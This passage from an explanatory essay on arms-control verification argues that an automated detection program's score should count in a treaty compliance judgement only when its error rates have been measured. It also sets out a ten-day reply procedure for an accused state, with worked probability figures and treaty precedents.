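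Independent corroboration can help only if the agency counts it correctly. The earlier figure of an 82% chance that an alert is correct after passing two independent tests depends on knowing the error rates of both. If nobody has measured the first program's error rates, the agency should leave that program's score out of the calculation. The chance based on the second test alone would then be only 4.5%.

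A complete ban would therefore exclude some useful, well-tested programs and allow readable models that perform badly. A better rule would let agencies use any tool to decide where to look, but count its score in a compliance judgement only if they have measured its error rates on similar cases. Otherwise, the rest of the evidence would have to support the judgement by itself. An accused state can't verify tests that its rival conducts in secret, so a body both sides trust should repeat them where possible.

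### A reply before the judgement

The accused state should be able to reply after analysts have reviewed the alert but before anyone makes a compliance judgement. Some treaties already provide for such an exchange. The test-ban treaty would give a state 48 hours to answer another member's request for clarification, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days. For the tenth launcher, the procedure could work like this:

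1. The agency orders new images and secures its log before the other side learns of the alert.
2. Diplomats privately send the other side the base, the time, a description of the object and the rule it may have broken. They also describe what evidence would settle the matter.
3. The accused state has ten days to reply. It can deny the facts by sending photographs of the crane, or accept them but deny the breach because the deadline for reporting a transfer hasn't passed. It can also challenge the method and ask a neutral team to run the program on images of cranes at similar bases.
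4. Analysts who didn't write the original assessment examine the reply.
5. The minister receives the reply together with the assessment, and must give written reasons for rejecting it.

A reply from the accused state can remove many of the false alarms that survive human review. In the earlier example, a careful reviewer passed on about nine alerts, of which 4.3 were real and five false. Suppose that innocent states can prove their innocence in 80% of the false cases, while violators invent a convincing excuse in 10% of the real ones. About 3.9 real violations and one false alarm would remain, and the share of alerts that were real would rise from 46% to 79%.

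A cheating state could use the ten days to move the launcher, so the agency orders its images first. An innocent state may refuse to open the shed because the shed holds some other military secret, so a refusal should count against the state less than a false answer would. If the launcher were part of an imminent attack, the government couldn't wait ten days, but it would then be deciding about defence and could judge compliance later.

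The accusing state also needs a deadline for responding to the accused state's explanation. After the August 1997 tremor near Novaya Zemlya, Russia correctly said the event had occurred under the sea, but the CIA did not accept this until November.
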